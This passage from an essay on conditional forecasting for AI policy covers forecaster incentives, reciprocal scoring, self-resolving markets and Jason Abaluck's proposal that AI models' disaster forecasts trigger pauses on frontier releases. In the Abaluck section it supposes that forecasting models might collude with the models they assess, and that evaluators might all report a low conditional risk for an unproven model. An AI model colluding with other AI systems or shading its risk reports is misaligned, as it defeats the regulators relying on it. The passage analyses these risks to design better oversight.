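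If a government uses the forecasts to choose a policy, forecasters can also gain by lying. An expert who prefers audits to licences might say that licences would double the risk. If the government then chooses audits, nobody ever tests the claim about licences. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that always choosing the best-looking option can weaken the incentive to be truthful, and that the fix is to give every option some chance of being chosen. To keep the incentives equal, the organiser would have to pay 20 times as much for accuracy on an option with a 5% chance of being chosen as on one that is certain to be chosen. For AI policy, this fix faces the same objection as the lottery.

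Reciprocal scoring lets the organisers pay people as soon as the other forecasters have answered, without waiting for the outcome. It can also reward answers to causal questions, because scoring them doesn't require any policy to pass. It is less clear whether it rewards true answers.

The 2021 experiment with members of the public is encouraging, but its conditions were unusually favourable. Participants tried to match a panel of superforecasters who were themselves competing to be right about real events a few weeks away. In a tournament about AI in 2100, neither the participants nor the forecasters they try to match earn anything for being right. The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) considers the experiment's method closer to a related technique than to reciprocal scoring itself. On a fuller measure of accuracy, which included how uncertain people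 were, the participants with reciprocal scoring also did slightly worse than those whose pay depended on real outcomes.

The COVID-19 forecasts show that skilled people can agree and still be wrong. The forecasters' median for US deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the true figure was just under 379,000. Their estimates of policy effects are harder to check. Later studies also found that banning large gatherings did relatively little, but they found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. Most forecasters seem to have been honest, since 12 of the 19 who completed a survey afterwards said they had always reported their exact beliefs. But if a whole panel honestly confuses "the law passed" with "someone imposed the law", reciprocal scoring will reward its members for sharing the confusion.

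Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, suggest paying people based on how close their forecasts are to that of a later forecaster who has seen more information. The market stops at random after one of the reports, and the last forecast is used in place of the true answer. This should help when information about the answer is scattered among many people. But nobody has yet seen what a licensing law does to the risk of an AI catastrophe, so the last forecaster might know everyone's arguments and still be far from the truth.

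### Are rough forecasts better than none?

Dynomight would like more conditional markets, but would treat their prices like observational statistics, as one piece of evidence to read sceptically. Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017), in *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments*, argue more broadly for numbers because they replace the vague language common in policy debates. If an adviser says that a law "could meaningfully reduce risk", no one can tell whether she means a tenth of the risk or most of it.

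In their 2022 paper, Karger and colleagues compare forecasts with business as usual, in which an organisation may defer to its highest-paid person. They imagine an adviser whose chosen policy lowers a 10% risk by two percentage points, and suppose that having experts predict each other's estimates would lead to a policy that lowers it by 2.4 points. Both figures are hypothetical and illustrate the gain they hope for.

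The defence is right that an unstated guess can contain all the same errors. An adviser who opposes a law because "countries with strict rules have had the worst accidents" makes the same mistake as in the worked example, and gives no figures that anyone could check. But precise numbers can also do harm, because a legislator who trusted the forecasts of 3.0% and 2.1% would vote against a law that would help, while one who guessed that it would help would be right.

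The reasons a policy would be adopted can help show which way the bias probably runs. If legislators usually pass a kind of law in response to danger, and forecasters still give a lower risk with the law than without it, then the true effect is probably larger than the forecasts suggest. If only cautious and cooperative governments would adopt a policy, its apparent benefit is probably too large. This reasoning is rough, but readers can apply it to published forecasts without new data.

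### Abaluck's trigger for regulation

The economist Jason Abaluck proposes using AI models' conditional forecasts of disaster to trigger regulation. He thinks the natural response to such a forecast is to pause the development of frontier models while people carry out a thorough audit. The pause would end once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen and stayed down for a fixed period.

His example shows how specific the questions would need to be. In it, OpenAI releases a future model, GPT-7, for general use through its API before June 2028, without stronger biosecurity safeguards such as customer checks for risky biology questions. The evaluators forecast the chance that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by June 2029 and that access to GPT-7 contributes substantially to it. He doesn't set a threshold for a pause, but he says that a risk of extinction above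 10% within a year would require immediate action.

Under the proposal, the forecasting models would run in sealed environments and output only probabilities and confidential explanations, so that they could not leak one company's code to another. They would come from different developers, to make it harder for them to collude with the models they assess. Companies that hid information could face heavy penalties. The forecasting models would first have to show that they can predict frequent events accurately, such as release dates and the test scores of unreleased models.

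A forecast of disaster can serve as an alarm without estimating how any policy would change the risk, which is an advantage. Abaluck acknowledges that forecasts of each possible regulation's effect on the risk would be more useful for choosing a response. He thinks those forecasts would depend heavily on the details of the regulation, while a forecast of disaster can show that some action is needed without showing which.

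But the trigger would make the most important forecasts, those above the threshold, impossible to score. If the threshold is a 10% chance of disaster and the evaluators give a release a 12% chance, the regulator stops the release and nobody finds out whether 12% was right.

Dynomight's coin example suggests another problem. Suppose an evaluator thinks a release is equally likely to carry an 18% or a 4% risk of disaster. The average, 11%, should trigger a pause. But if the evaluator expects the others to find out which risk is correct, and the regulator to allow the release only if the risk is 4%, then its forecast of disaster given a release is 4%. If every evaluator reasoned this way, they could all report 4% for a model that none of them had found to be safe. The regulator could avoid this by asking what the risk would be if the company released the model tomorrow regardless of the forecasts.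 Asking the same question with the safeguards in place would also give an estimate of the safeguards' effect.
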